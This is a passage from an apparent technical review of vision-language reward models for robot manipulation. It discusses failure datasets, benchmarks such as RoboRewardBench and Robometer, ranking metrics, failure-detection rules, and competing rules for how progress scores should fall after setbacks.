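A simulated fall follows the physics of falling, at least approximately, unlike a rewound video. The simulator can also supply thousands of examples of an event that is rare in ordinary recordings. However, it produces only failures that someone thought to program. The Isaac Sim episodes all involve placing an object in a container, so they don't cover spilled liquid or tangled cloth. A planner given a shifted target may also fail differently from a learned policy that hesitates or targets the wrong object.

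The trained DenseReward model has an average error of 0.081 on a 0-to-1 progress scale. The error is the same on the Isaac Sim episodes but rises to 0.259 on real DROID videos, which is still well below the 0.480 to 0.538 of the seven other models in the comparison. Part of the advantage comes from having learned the labelling rules, since models trained on other data were not taught how fast the score should decay after a fall.

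Fang and colleagues also trained a version without any failures, and its overall error was 0.131. This comparison has the same problem as the RoboReward ablation, because the test contains the same kinds of failure, with the same kind of labels, as the training data. Fang and colleagues also tested RoboReward independently. On the DROID videos, RoboReward 4B had an error of 0.534, almost the same as its base model's 0.532, while the 8B version improved on its base model from 0.538 to 0.484. RoboReward learned to grade whole attempts, so frame-by-frame progress is a demanding test for it, but these results give little evidence that its training on failures helps with that task.

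### The case for recording more failures

Tian and colleagues argue in their position paper that the field needs far more recordings of real robots performing badly.

1. A policy trained or selected with a reward model can improve only as far as that model's judgement allows.
2. Current reward models give high scores to behaviour that people would reject.
3. They do so largely because they have had too little contact with real failures.
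4. Edited failures, general pretraining and hand-made progress rules are not adequate substitutes.

They argue that laboratories and companies should therefore collect, keep and release their failures. The first premise is the least controversial, although a policy that gets feedback from another source, such as a human success label, depends less on the reward model.

To test the second, Tian and colleagues compared the RoboArena evaluators' scores with those of three models: ReWiND retrained on Open X-Embodiment, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict progress. They added up each model's scores over all frames of an attempt, then checked how often the totals put two attempts in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would give an agreement of 0.5. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking and placing, in the low to mid 0.6s for reorienting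 objects and pouring, and 0.52 to 0.62 for using tools.

Adding up the scores is a questionable way to rank attempts, because it rewards time spent at a moderately high score. Suppose a perfect progress model scores the ten-second clean success once a second, from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 5.5. In the attempt that stalls at the edge of the shelf, suppose progress reaches 0.7 after seven seconds and stays there until the twentieth. The total is 11.9, so the failure ranks higher. It also ranks higher on average score, by 0.60 to 0.55. The success ranks higher if both recordings last twenty seconds and it keeps its score of 1.0 to the end. Otherwise, some of the disagreement with human evaluators could come from adding up the scores and not from the models.

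Agreement on order also doesn't show that a model scores failures too highly, because the model could be scoring successes too low instead. The direct evidence for over-rewarding comes from individual videos. In one, recorded on the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another, nuts spilled outside the plate during pouring while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. These are clear errors, but a few examples can't show how common such errors are.

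Tian and colleagues test the third premise, a causal claim, by adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding images from real failed attempts improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, accuracy improved only when they also supplied a score for each moment of a failed attempt, and the gain was about 10%. In one case the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper, and GVL lowered its score sharply at the drop only when the prompt included an example scored this way.

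RoboArena has no such moment-by-moment scores, so Tian and colleagues had GVL generate them, with people deciding only which of two attempts was better. The researchers asked GVL to score the pair ten times, kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference, and used the scores for the worse attempt as the example.

The experiment is good evidence that recorded failures can help, but it does not establish that their absence is the main cause of the errors. It involves one model, and the examples come from the same tasks as the test. None of the three conditions adds extra successes or edited failures in place of the recorded failures. Extra successes might have helped too, since GVL's developers found that solved examples of successful attempts also improve its ordering of frames. Comparing equal numbers of recorded and edited failures in the prompt would be the most relevant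 test of the fourth premise. Tian and colleagues instead argue that an altered success cannot reproduce how a policy reacts to the consequences of its own mistakes. The contrast between a rewound grasp and a real drop supports their argument.

Tian and colleagues also answer several objections. VLMs' web training data already includes accidents and failures, but they argue that these examples don't show which robot behaviour a person would penalise. Reward models lack touch and sound, but people can judge the same videos without them. In response to the proposal that a model estimate its own uncertainty, they say that how often it accepts failures is very hard to calibrate from successes alone. This seems correct, although calibration might need far fewer recorded failures than training does. They accept that formal rules for success could complement learned rewards, but consider such rules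 hard to write for the full variety of tasks.

The effort and expense of collecting failures is a harder objection to answer. Collection takes robot time and puts hardware at risk, and someone has to reset the scene and match the starting positions for each attempt. Tian and colleagues accept this. They mainly ask organisations to stop throwing away failures that already occur in routine operation and debugging. Keeping these requires little extra robot time, though someone still has to label the recordings.

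Keeping more failures does not necessarily make them more varied either, because they will come from whatever robots and policies the contributing organisations use. Lee and colleagues had already criticised RoboArena for covering a single platform. Tian and colleagues propose evaluation at more sites under shared procedures. They also propose a cycle in which recorded failures improve simulators, which then produce a wider range of failures for training. They think simulation alone struggles with complex dynamics and rare events. DenseReward's much higher error on real video is consistent with that, even though its training data included 1,486 failures from DROID.

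## Grading and ranking whole attempts

A failed attempt is only useful for testing once someone has judged how good it was. Judging a whole attempt usually means grading it on a fixed scale or choosing the better of two attempts. RoboRewardBench, the test set that accompanies the RoboReward models, uses grades. Robometer relied more on comparisons, which don't require anyone to decide exactly how good a failed attempt was.

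### A five-point scale for the end state

Lee and colleagues chose five grades over a continuous scale because people can apply the grades more consistently and the two worked about equally well in simulated training.

| Grade | Name | End state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No success | No change that matters for the goal |
| 2 | Minimal progress | A small but insufficient change towards the goal |
| 3 | Partial completion | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
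| 4 | Near completion | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Perfect completion | Every requirement met |

The grade depends only on the end state, with no time limit, so both successful cup attempts get a 5, although one robot needed a second try. The attempt that ended in a drop would probably get a 1, even though the arm had carried the cup most of the way, because the cup rolled away and ended up no closer to the shelf than when the robot started.

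The hovering cup is harder to score. Lee and colleagues count failing to release the gripper as a minor fault if the object is otherwise where it should be, which suggests a 4. But a cup held at the edge of a shelf is arguably not on the shelf, and missing the main spatial requirement means a 3.

The red cup is more of a problem because the prompt that Lee and colleagues wrote for GPT-5 mini, which checked the grades, lists a wrong object as an example of both grade 1 and grade 3. GPT-5 mini is also instructed to reject an example if the instruction names a different main object from the one in the video. Taken literally, that would remove many wrong-object failures from the dataset. This might help explain why RoboReward later gave full marks to a robot that picked up the wrong object, but that is a guess.

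Lee and colleagues don't give the boundaries they used to convert RoboArena's 0-to-100 scores into grades. With equal bands of 20 points, attempts scoring 61 and 79 would both get a 4, but an attempt scoring 81 would get a 5. RoboArena's evaluators also weren't using this rubric. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, point out that some RoboArena recordings show the robot undoing partial progress that the evaluator gave it credit for. The converted grade for such an attempt would be too high for its end state.

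### Accepting or rejecting a proposed grade

The annotator who checked the test examples could accept or reject each proposed grade but not change it. Lee and colleagues drew the final test set from the accepted examples.

Accepting a proposed grade is easier than choosing one. An annotator who would have given the hovering cup a 3 might still accept a 4 as reasonable. The human check therefore shows that a grade is defensible, but another grade might be equally defensible. This matters when the best models' average errors are less than one grade.

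Dropping rejected examples probably also makes the test easier, because the examples on which a person and GPT-5 mini disagree are likely to include many of the ambiguous attempts, which a reward model would find difficult. Regrading them would have kept them in the test. Each example had only one reviewer, so we can't tell how closely two people would agree, and we have no human error rate to compare with the models'.

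### Results for 22 models

RoboRewardBench contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. Lee and colleagues gave 22 VLMs the instruction and video for each episode and asked for a grade. The table shows the mean absolute error for nine of them. As in the ablation, the overall figure weights all 23 subsets equally.

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
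| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If the five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models had a larger error.

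These results cover general-purpose models only up to the end of 2025. The GPT-5 mini version dates from August 2025 and GPT-5.2 from that December. GPT-5.2 had a higher error than both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, so newer models were not always better.

GPT-5 mini's second place needs some caution because the model was used to help create the test. Its error is 0.201 lower than Qwen3-VL 8B's overall, but 0.015 higher on RoboArena, where human evaluators gave the grades. This pattern would be expected if GPT-5 mini benefited from agreeing with its own judgements, though RoboArena also differs from the rest of the test in other ways.

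Performance also varies widely between subsets. RoboReward 8B has an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.394 on a set in which two arms handle a towel. The amount of training data may explain part of this, as the first set had 2,384 training examples and the second had only 161. It can't explain all of it, because the model has an error of 0.493 on another set with just 97 training examples. On Austin VIOLA, which includes setting a table and making coffee, training on RoboReward raised the error of the base model, Qwen3-VL 8B, from 0.700 to 1.200. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robotics data, has an error of 0.300 on Austin VIOLA and 2.070 on the two-armed towel tasks.

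With swings this large, RoboReward 8B's 0.026 lead over GPT-5 mini depends on how the subsets are combined. One subset has only 19 episodes but counts as much as RoboArena, which has 1,000. Weighting every episode equally would widen the lead, with errors of about 0.70 for RoboReward 8B and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 mini has the lower error on 12 of the 23 subsets. Someone choosing a reward model for a particular robot would learn more from the subset closest to that robot than from the average.

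Mean absolute error also doesn't distinguish between grades that are too high and too low. Lee and colleagues describe mistakes of both kinds by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave a 5 to a robot that missed a drawer handle and left the drawer closed, and a 5 to one that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down, but a 2 to a robot that opened the drawer. When they asked the model to describe the video of the missed handle, it identified the objects correctly but described the gripper closing on the handle and pulling. It seems to have filled in a typical sequence of events. Its description of the successful attempt stopped before the drawer opened, so it seems to have missed the decisive moment.

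The Robometer paper reports the main later test on RoboRewardBench. Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer on RoboReward's data alone and reached an error of 0.75. RoboReward 4B, which uses the same base model and data, has an error of about 0.85, so the improvement came from the training method.

### Learning from comparisons

Robometer is a VLM with about four billion parameters, built on Qwen3-VL. In training, it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames. For each frame of the first video, it estimates progress and the probability that the task is complete, using only the frames up to that point. After both videos, it estimates the probability that the first one shows a better attempt at the instruction. Both videos have the same number of frames so that the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

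The progress loss applies to expert demonstrations, where the target is the time label. The model spreads its estimate over ten levels between 0 and 1, and the loss is lower the more probability it puts near the target. The preference loss applies to the pair:

L_pref = −log p,

where p is the probability the model gives to the video that really was better. The loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1, so confident mistakes are expensive. Training minimises the sum of these two losses and a third for recognising success.

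Suppose the pair consists of the clean success and the attempt in which the robot dropped the blue cup. The preference loss requires only that the dropped-cup attempt be labeled a failure. No one has to decide how much progress the robot had made before the drop, or how much was left afterwards. If the clean success comes first in the pair, its frames also contribute to the progress loss. If the failed attempt comes first, its frames have no progress targets, so the model learns only from the comparison.

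A comparison of two attempts contains less information than a progress curve. It doesn't show when a cup fell, for example, or how much worse the attempt became. Two failures form a useful pair only if something besides the failure label ranks them, such as RoboArena's human scores. Liang and colleagues therefore add pairs made by rewinding videos or swapping instructions.

Robometer learns partly by comparing pairs of videos, but in most applications it takes a single video and outputs progress. The comparisons can improve this output only indirectly, through the parts of the network that the two outputs share. Processing both videos together still helps a great deal in training. When Liang and colleagues instead had the model score each video separately and compared the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, its agreement with the true ranking fell by about half.

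### A million training videos, most without failures

RBM-1M, the dataset behind Robometer, has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people. Each combination of video and instruction counts as one trajectory, so an attempt recorded by two cameras can appear twice. One source supplies 216,911 trajectories from 34,098 long recordings because Liang and colleagues also count the shorter steps within each recording.

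About 140,000 of RBM-1M's trajectories, or 13%, come from sources that mix successes and failures. About 102,000 of these are simulated. The other 38,000 or so come from real robots and make up under 4% of the dataset, and many of them show successes. RoboReward's training set, which is also part of RBM-1M, adds a few thousand more RoboArena examples. RBM-1M is far larger than earlier collections for training reward models, but it contains far fewer recorded failures than its total size suggests.

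Some of the labels on these attempts are also unreliable. SOAR, a collection of 16,812 trajectories in RBM-1M, comes from robots that practised without supervision while a VLM chose the tasks and judged the results. Liang and colleagues found impossible tasks, tasks already under way in the first frame, and wrong judgments. They filtered the recordings with another VLM, discarding 45% of the original set. The remaining attempts are used only for comparisons, because the recordings often end well before or after the moment of success.

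Liang and colleagues assembled RBM-EVAL, a test set in two parts. The in-distribution part has 25,726 trajectories from datasets related to those in RBM-1M. The out-of-distribution part consists of new recordings from three universities, made in scenes that do not appear in the training data. The recordings show five types of robot, as well as human hands, and three of these six are absent from RBM-1M. The paper's text lists 976 trajectories in the out-of-distribution part, but a table of the robot recordings adds up to 571. Videos of human hands may account for some of the difference.

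Each task in the new recordings has failed, suboptimal and successful attempts, with "suboptimal" again as the middle grade. This gives every task a useful range of quality, but many of the failures seem to have been deliberate, and a person acting out a failure may not make the same mistakes as a policy.

### Measuring agreement with a ranking

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by checking every pair of items. If C pairs are in the right order and D pairs are in the wrong order, then for n attempts

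τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The denominator is the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking gets 1, a fully reversed one gets −1, and random scores average about 0. In this version of tau, called tau-a, a tie adds nothing to C or D but still counts in the denominator. As an example, suppose two models give final scores to four attempts to shelve the blue cup.

| Attempt, best to worst | Model A (0 to 1) | Model B (1 to 5) |
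|---|---|---|
| Cup on the shelf | 0.9 | 5 |
| Cup held at the edge of the shelf | 0.6 | 5 |
| Cup dropped on the way | 0.7 | 5 |
| Cup never touched | 0.1 | 1 |

Model A orders five of the six pairs correctly but scores the dropped cup above the hovering one, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Model B orders the three pairs involving the untouched cup correctly and ties on the other three, so τ = 3/6, or 0.50. Model B puts no pair in the wrong order, but it gives two failed attempts the maximum score.

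Tau doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A model that scored these attempts 0.54, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51 would get a perfect 1, but noise or a slightly misplaced threshold could easily erase the differences. Liang and colleagues therefore also report the average difference in final score between successful and failed attempts at the same task.

### How well the models rank new attempts

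Liang and colleagues compared the models' final scores with the order of failed, suboptimal and successful attempts in the out-of-distribution recordings. The table also gives VOC on the successful attempts, which they calculated with Pearson's correlation instead of the more usual rank correlation. Pearson's correlation is highest when progress rises in a straight line with time.

| Model | VOC on successes | Kendall's tau |
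|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, retrained on RBM-1M | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, RoboReward data only | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The version that Liang and colleagues published at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026 has the same figures. Both versions give Robometer's tau as 0.66 in the text but 0.64 in the tables. Without ties, a tau of 0.64 would mean that the model puts 82% of pairs in the right order. Robometer is about as accurate when it compares two videos directly, at 82.5% for attempts of different quality. Its accuracy rises to 97.6% when the videos show different tasks and it has to choose the one that matches the instruction. Recognising the right task is evidently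 much easier than judging how well the robot did it.

RoboReward 8B grades much more accurately than RoboReward 4B on RoboRewardBench, but it has no advantage here. GPT-5 mini drops even further, from second place in grading to a tau of 0.19. Liang and colleagues attribute the strong grading results of larger models to RoboRewardBench's five discrete grades and its focus on the final frame. The change of method also matters, at least for GPT-5 mini, which graded a normal video on RoboRewardBench but assigned percentages to shuffled frames here. Its poor result may therefore reflect GVL more than its ability to judge an attempt.

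Other conditions favoured Robometer. RoboReward has only five possible scores, so it will produce more ties. It was also trained to grade complete videos, but Liang and colleagues report running it separately on each frame to obtain a progress curve. If its final scores came from the last frame alone, they would understate its ability. Robo-Dopamine normally receives an image of the goal, but Liang and colleagues left it out because the other models don't use one. In tests by TOPReward's developers, TOPReward had a VOC of 0.94 and Robometer 0.86, while in this comparison Robometer has 0.94 and TOPReward 0.40. Each team found its own model best on its own recordings, so a test by a third group would be more convincing than either result.

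### Why the comparisons helped

Comparing versions of Robometer avoids most of these problems because the architecture and test stay the same. Liang and colleagues trained one version on progress alone, a second with comparisons but no failed attempts, and a third with both comparisons and failed attempts.

| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Success–failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
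| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC hardly changes, although tau doubles and the gap between successes and failures quadruples. Someone who tested these three models only on successful demonstrations would have no reason to prefer the last one. Models also ranked differently on VOC and tau when Liang and colleagues tested them on RoboFAC, a mostly simulated dataset with 9,440 failures and 1,282 successes. After full fine-tuning on this dataset, the base VLM reached a VOC of 0.727 but a tau of only 0.102. Robometer, without fine-tuning on it, had a lower VOC of 0.652 and a much higher tau of 0.436.

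More than two-thirds of the improvement in tau came from comparisons with rewound videos and with other tasks, before training included any failed attempts. In a separate ablation, removing the rewound videos reduced tau from 0.643 to 0.480, while removing the pairs that contrast attempts of different quality reduced it to 0.585. These results support editing more strongly than the RoboReward ablation does, because the test consists of recorded failures on unfamiliar setups, including some types of robot absent from the training data. They don't establish that edited failures can replace recorded ones, because the version without rewinding still had recorded failures and the full mixture did best.

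Adding failures helped more in simulation than on the real recordings. Liang and colleagues trained on 1,709 successful demonstrations from the LIBERO suites and tested on 90 other LIBERO tasks. Adding comparisons raised tau from 0.63 to 0.74, and adding 1,929 failures raised it to 0.92. They had produced both the training and test failures by adding random noise to the robot's actions, so the two sets closely resembled each other, which may explain the larger benefit.

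Even in the best version, successful attempts on the real recordings score on average only 0.32 higher than failures, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is often large enough to identify the better of two attempts, but it is less adequate for deciding from one score whether a robot has failed.

### From a ranking to a failure alarm

Liang and colleagues' failure-detection test on 100 attempts requires that harder decision. Each attempt's true class is success, suboptimal or failure, but the detector can only output success or failure, and a suboptimal attempt counts as a failure. Of the 70 attempts counted as failures, half involved an irreversible event such as a drop or spill, and half made too little progress.

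The failure detector calculates the correlation between Robometer's progress scores and time over a short sliding window, usually of five scores. It reports a failure if the correlation falls below −0.5. If that never happens, or if Robometer's separate success output reaches 0.5, the attempt counts as a success. The table gives the share of failures that each method detected and the share of successes that it did not flag as failures.

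| Method | Failures detected | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| VLAC | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Policy's own uncertainty | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Robometer best balanced detecting failures with recognizing successes, although it missed nearly a quarter of failures and wrongly flagged three in ten successes. It did worst on towel folding, where it detected 54% of failures and recognized 56% of successes, barely better than chance. GPT-5 mini labeled most failed and suboptimal attempts as successes. RoboReward 4B confused suboptimal attempts with successes more often than Robometer did.

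These rates are a better guide than the F1 scores in the same paper, which don't seem to measure the same thing for every method. The uncertainty method never detected a failure, so its F1 for detecting failures should be 0, but the paper reports 0.48. VLAC detected nearly every failure, but its reported F1 is only 0.16. Both figures make more sense as scores for detecting successes. VLAC's F1 for detecting failures over all 100 attempts would be about 0.81, the same as Robometer's reported average, even though VLAC raised a false alarm on nine in ten successes.

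The alarm rule also has weaknesses, because correlation depends on the direction of a change and ignores its size. If Robometer's scores are 0.70, 0.71, 0.69, 0.70 and 0.68 while the arm hovers at the shelf, their correlation with time is about −0.69. The rule correctly reports a failure, but only because of a wobble of a few hundredths. The same wobble during a careful pause in a good attempt would also set off the alarm unless the success output overrode it. If the hovering arm's scores rose very slightly instead, the rule would count the attempt as a success. It would also count an attempt as a success if the robot picked up the red cup and its score stayed low but never fell.

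## What a progress score should do after a setback

Using a drop in the score to detect failure assumes that the score should fall when something goes wrong. Whether it should, and by how much, depends on what the score represents.

### One drop, four correct answers

In an invented example, a robot has to put a blue cup on a shelf. Grasping the cup, lifting it, placing it and letting go each count for a quarter of the task. The robot has grasped and lifted the cup, and is three seconds from finishing, when the cup slips and lands upright on the table nearby. This robot usually picks up what it drops.

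| Quantity | Just before the drop | Just after | Cup lifted again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-state progress | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Tally of completed actions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected time to completion | 3 s | 9 s | 3 s |
| Value under this policy | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

After the drop, task-state progress falls to zero because it counts only what the robot has achieved and not lost. The tally does not change, because the robot did grasp and lift the cup. The time to completion grows because the arm has to come back for the cup. To calculate the value, suppose the only reward is 1 for finishing, and the policy acts ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.999. Suppose also that it finishes 97% of the time from just before the drop, with 30 actions left, and 92% of the time from just after, with 90 left. The value then falls from 0.97 × 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.94 to 0.92 × 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

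All four answers are correct, but a model trained to give one of them will look wrong in a test based on another. Only the last two depend on the policy. For a robot that never retrieves fallen cups, the value would drop to zero and the time to completion would not be finite. Liang and colleagues make the same point in their survey. For models that estimate value, their benchmark checks only the direction of the change. They also scored real attempts both by task state and by a tally of actions, and the two final scores differed in over a third of cases.

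The value of a state also depends on what help is available. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates failure alarms, treats recoverability as depending on both the state and the intervention. Losing a cup is a smaller setback if someone can hand it back than if the robot has to find it. The paper also calculates the expected effort of finishing, including resets and further attempts, which can rise a lot even if the robot almost always succeeds in the end.

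Time-to-completion labels don't show a setback within a single recording. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) trains a reward model to predict the remaining steps as a fraction of the whole, with the target −(T − t)/T. This equals t/T − 1, the usual time label minus 1, so it rises steadily even while a cup is falling. A model trained on enough recordings can still learn to lower its estimate after a drop, but only if some of those recordings contain drops. Frames with a lifted cup usually have about three seconds left and frames with a fallen cup about nine, so the best prediction decreases when the cup drops, even though the labels in each recording keep rising.

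### Retreats, pauses, spills and a different order

If the gripper reaches the cup at a bad angle and backs away to try again, the robot hasn't undone any of the task. Task-state progress should therefore stay level, and value may rise because the next grasp is more likely to hold. *Event2Reward* likewise counts a failed grasp as a regression only if the robot already had hold of the object. But if the robot is holding the cup and puts it down to get a better grip, task-state progress falls while value rises. A training method that penalises every fall in progress would discourage this sensible correction, at least until the reward for lifting the cup again made up for the penalty.

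According to Liang and colleagues, a model that measures visual distance from the goal can score a robot's retreat as lost progress, while a model trained on time labels can score it as progress whether or not it helps.

A pause leaves task-state progress and the tally unchanged. If the arm stops for five seconds in front of the shelf and then continues, the expected time to completion should also be about the same before and after the pause. In the recording, however, the frame before the pause has eight seconds left and the identical-looking frame after it has three. Value changes little unless there is a deadline. The success probability in *RESCUE* counts only success within the time left for the attempt, so a long enough pause would lower it.

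In the cup example, task-state progress fell a long way while the value barely moved, but an irreversible spill can lower the value far more than task-state progress. Suppose a robot has to put a napkin, a spoon and a glass of juice on a tray. The napkin and spoon are in place and the glass is halfway there when the juice spills, and there is no more juice in the house. If each item counts for a third of the task, task-state progress falls from 0.83 to 0.67. The value falls to zero if only a complete tray earns a reward.

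*RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark of how policies recover from mistakes, calls a state recoverable if the original instruction still applies and other policies could complete the task. By this definition, the fallen cup is recoverable even for a robot that never picks anything up, but the juice isn't. A task-state score can't distinguish the two cases, so an operator deciding whether to stop an attempt would also need an estimate of value or recoverability.

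A robot could also load the tray in a different order. Liu and colleagues test whether a model gives a subtask the same gain in score wherever it comes in the sequence. They take each subtask's median gain over the valid orders and calculate

(G − D)/(G + D),

where G is the root-mean-square size of those medians and D is the root-mean-square deviation from them. A model that gives identical, non-zero gains gets 1.

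It is reasonable to require that a subtask add the same amount of task-state progress in every order, but a perfect value model would fail this requirement. Suppose only the spoon and the glass are left, and the robot succeeds with the spoon 80% of the time and with the glass 50% of the time. With no discounting, the value starts at 0.4. Placing the glass raises the value by 0.4 if it goes first (from 0.4 to 0.8) and by 0.5 if it goes second (from 0.5 to 1). Placing the spoon raises it by 0.1 if it goes first and by 0.2 if it goes second. The perfect model therefore scores 0.74. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same subtask need not contribute equally in every order.

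### How far task progress should fall

Even developers who agree to score the state of the task need a rule for the size of the fall. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, the predecessor of SARM2, solve a different problem, which is that operators work at different speeds. They divide a task into stages and give each stage a fixed share of the scale, equal to the average fraction of a recording that it takes up. The target during stage k is

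y = Pₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖτ,

where Pₖ₋₁ is the combined share of the earlier stages, ᾱₖ is the share of this one, and τ runs from 0 to 1 during the stage. If the stages up to flattening a T-shirt take 40% of the time on average, a flattened shirt gets 0.4 in every recording. With plain time labels, the same state could get anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

Within a stage, SARM's target still rises with elapsed time, and it never falls. Chen and colleagues excluded recordings with missing stages or serious mistakes, so the model learns about setbacks only from rewound video. They tested it on 36 attempts by folding policies: 12 successful, 12 partial and 12 failed. SARM sorted 35 into the right category, compared with 30 for a version trained without rewinding. The two versions were almost equally accurate on demonstrations, with squared errors of 0.009 and 0.008. Rewinding evidently lowers the model's scores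 for poor attempts. However, the sorting used final and average scores, so it didn't test whether the score fell at the right moment or by the right amount.

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit rule for how far the score should fall. Every subtask gets an equal share, and progress is (k + p)/K, where k is the number of completed subtasks, p is progress in the current one and K is the total number of subtasks. If a robot assembling a model aeroplane drops a screw halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks, p goes straight to zero but the six completed subtasks keep their credit, so the score falls from 6.5/9 (0.72) to 6/9 (0.67). If the screw is misaligned but still in the gripper, progress rises more slowly instead.

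This rule matches the usual idea of losing a step, and it lowers the score immediately. But it assumes that earlier subtasks stay complete, so an arm that knocks the wing off the aeroplane would keep the credit for attaching it. It also lowers the score by the same amount whether a screw slips back into its tray or rolls under the table. That amount depends on the list of subtasks the user supplies. If the list had fewer, larger subtasks, dropping the same screw could take away more of the total score.

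The choice of target affects what a model learns. Cao and colleagues trained Robometer on its original targets and on their own, then checked how often its scores fell and recovered around an annotated failure. The new targets raised that rate from 60% to 70% on the aeroplane and from 49% to 85% on a model car. The test annotations follow the same scheme as the new targets, which gives the version trained on them an advantage.

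A model that estimates changes in progress also needs a rule for adding them up. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) scales a negative change by the progress already made and a positive change by the progress still to be made. An estimate of −0.5 therefore lowers progress from 0.8 to 0.4, but only from 0.2 to 0.1. This keeps the total between 0 and 1, but equal and opposite estimates don't cancel. After the drop from 0.8 to 0.4, an estimate of +0.5 would raise progress only to 0.7.

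*Event2Reward* avoids choosing a number. Its premise is that nobody can say exactly how much progress remains after a cup falls, but there is clearly less than before. For a setback followed by a recovery, the training penalty is

[p − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m]₊²,

where p is the score after the loss, pₐ the score before it, pᵣ the score after recovery and m a margin. The subscript + means that negative results count as zero. If pₐ is 0.6, pᵣ is 0.5 and m is 0.1, any score up to 0.4 is free of penalty. This is easier to defend than a precise target, but it treats a fall to 0.4 and a fall to 0 as equally good. The depth of the fall then comes from whatever else the model has learned.

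Researchers also disagree about when the score should start to rise again. *Event2Reward* does not count renewed motion as recovery until the robot has restored what it lost. Liu and colleagues expect the score to rise during a recovery attempt, even one that then fails, and to fall once the failure is visible. An arm on its way back to a fallen cup hasn't restored anything yet, so their expectation suits a score that measures value or time to completion better than one that measures task-state progress.

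### ReSTEP's target rule

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* was released in October 2026 with ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 parcel and medicine-bottle episodes recorded on an AgiBot G02 robot. In 1,953 of them, the robot centres a parcel, flips it to show the label and pushes it away, skipping any step the parcel doesn't need. In the other 1,203, it picks up a medicine bottle, turns the code towards a camera and places the bottle in a basket. Some of the bottle episodes show a policy working on its own until an operator steps in to correct it.

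The annotated errors include drops and empty grasps. Only 263 episodes contain an error, including 179 of the 244 episodes with operator corrections. The parcel task has 18 error intervals, compared with 400 for the bottle task.

Each stage has a fixed share of the scale, as in SARM. Outside errors, the target rises in a straight line. During an error it falls by

β = min(α, v/L)

per frame, where α is the slope before the error, v is progress when the error starts and L is its length in frames. The v/L term stops progress from going below zero. After the error, the rule recalculates the upward slope so that the target reaches the stage's usual end value on time.

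Suppose a stage runs from 0.2 to 0.5 over 100 frames, with an error from frame 40 to frame 60. The slope before the error, α, is 0.3/100, or 0.003 per frame, so progress reaches 0.32 at frame 40. Since α is smaller than v/L, which is 0.32/20, or 0.016, the target falls by 0.003 per frame for 20 frames, to 0.26. The target must then rise by 0.24 in the remaining 40 frames, so the slope doubles to 0.006.

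The fall in the target in this example depends only on how long the error lasted, not on how severe it was. A cup that drops in 10 frames would lower the target by 0.03, while 40 frames of harmless fumbling would lower it by 0.12. An empty grasp lowers the target even if the robot never held the object, contrary to the rule in *Event2Reward*. The slope doubles because the stage must finish at 0.5, not because the robot recovered especially well.

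The rule can also take away credit for an earlier stage. If a 30-frame error had started at frame 10, the target would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.14. The stage began at 0.2, so the target would have dropped below that level even if everything from the previous stage was still in place. Cao and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method, which adds up small losses and so can leave progress almost unchanged after a sudden drop or push it below the credit for completed subtasks.

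A more basic limitation is that every ReSTEP episode ends in success. The formula for the upward slope needs a completed stage, so it can't produce a target for the spilled juice or for a robot that carries on to the shelf with an empty gripper. The dataset is a good source of real mistakes followed by recovery, but it can't be used to test how a model scores attempts in which the robot never recovers. The paper describes the targets as a proxy, and the underlying annotations are planned for release, so other researchers could apply a different rule to the same mistakes.

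### Two plausible stages and one score

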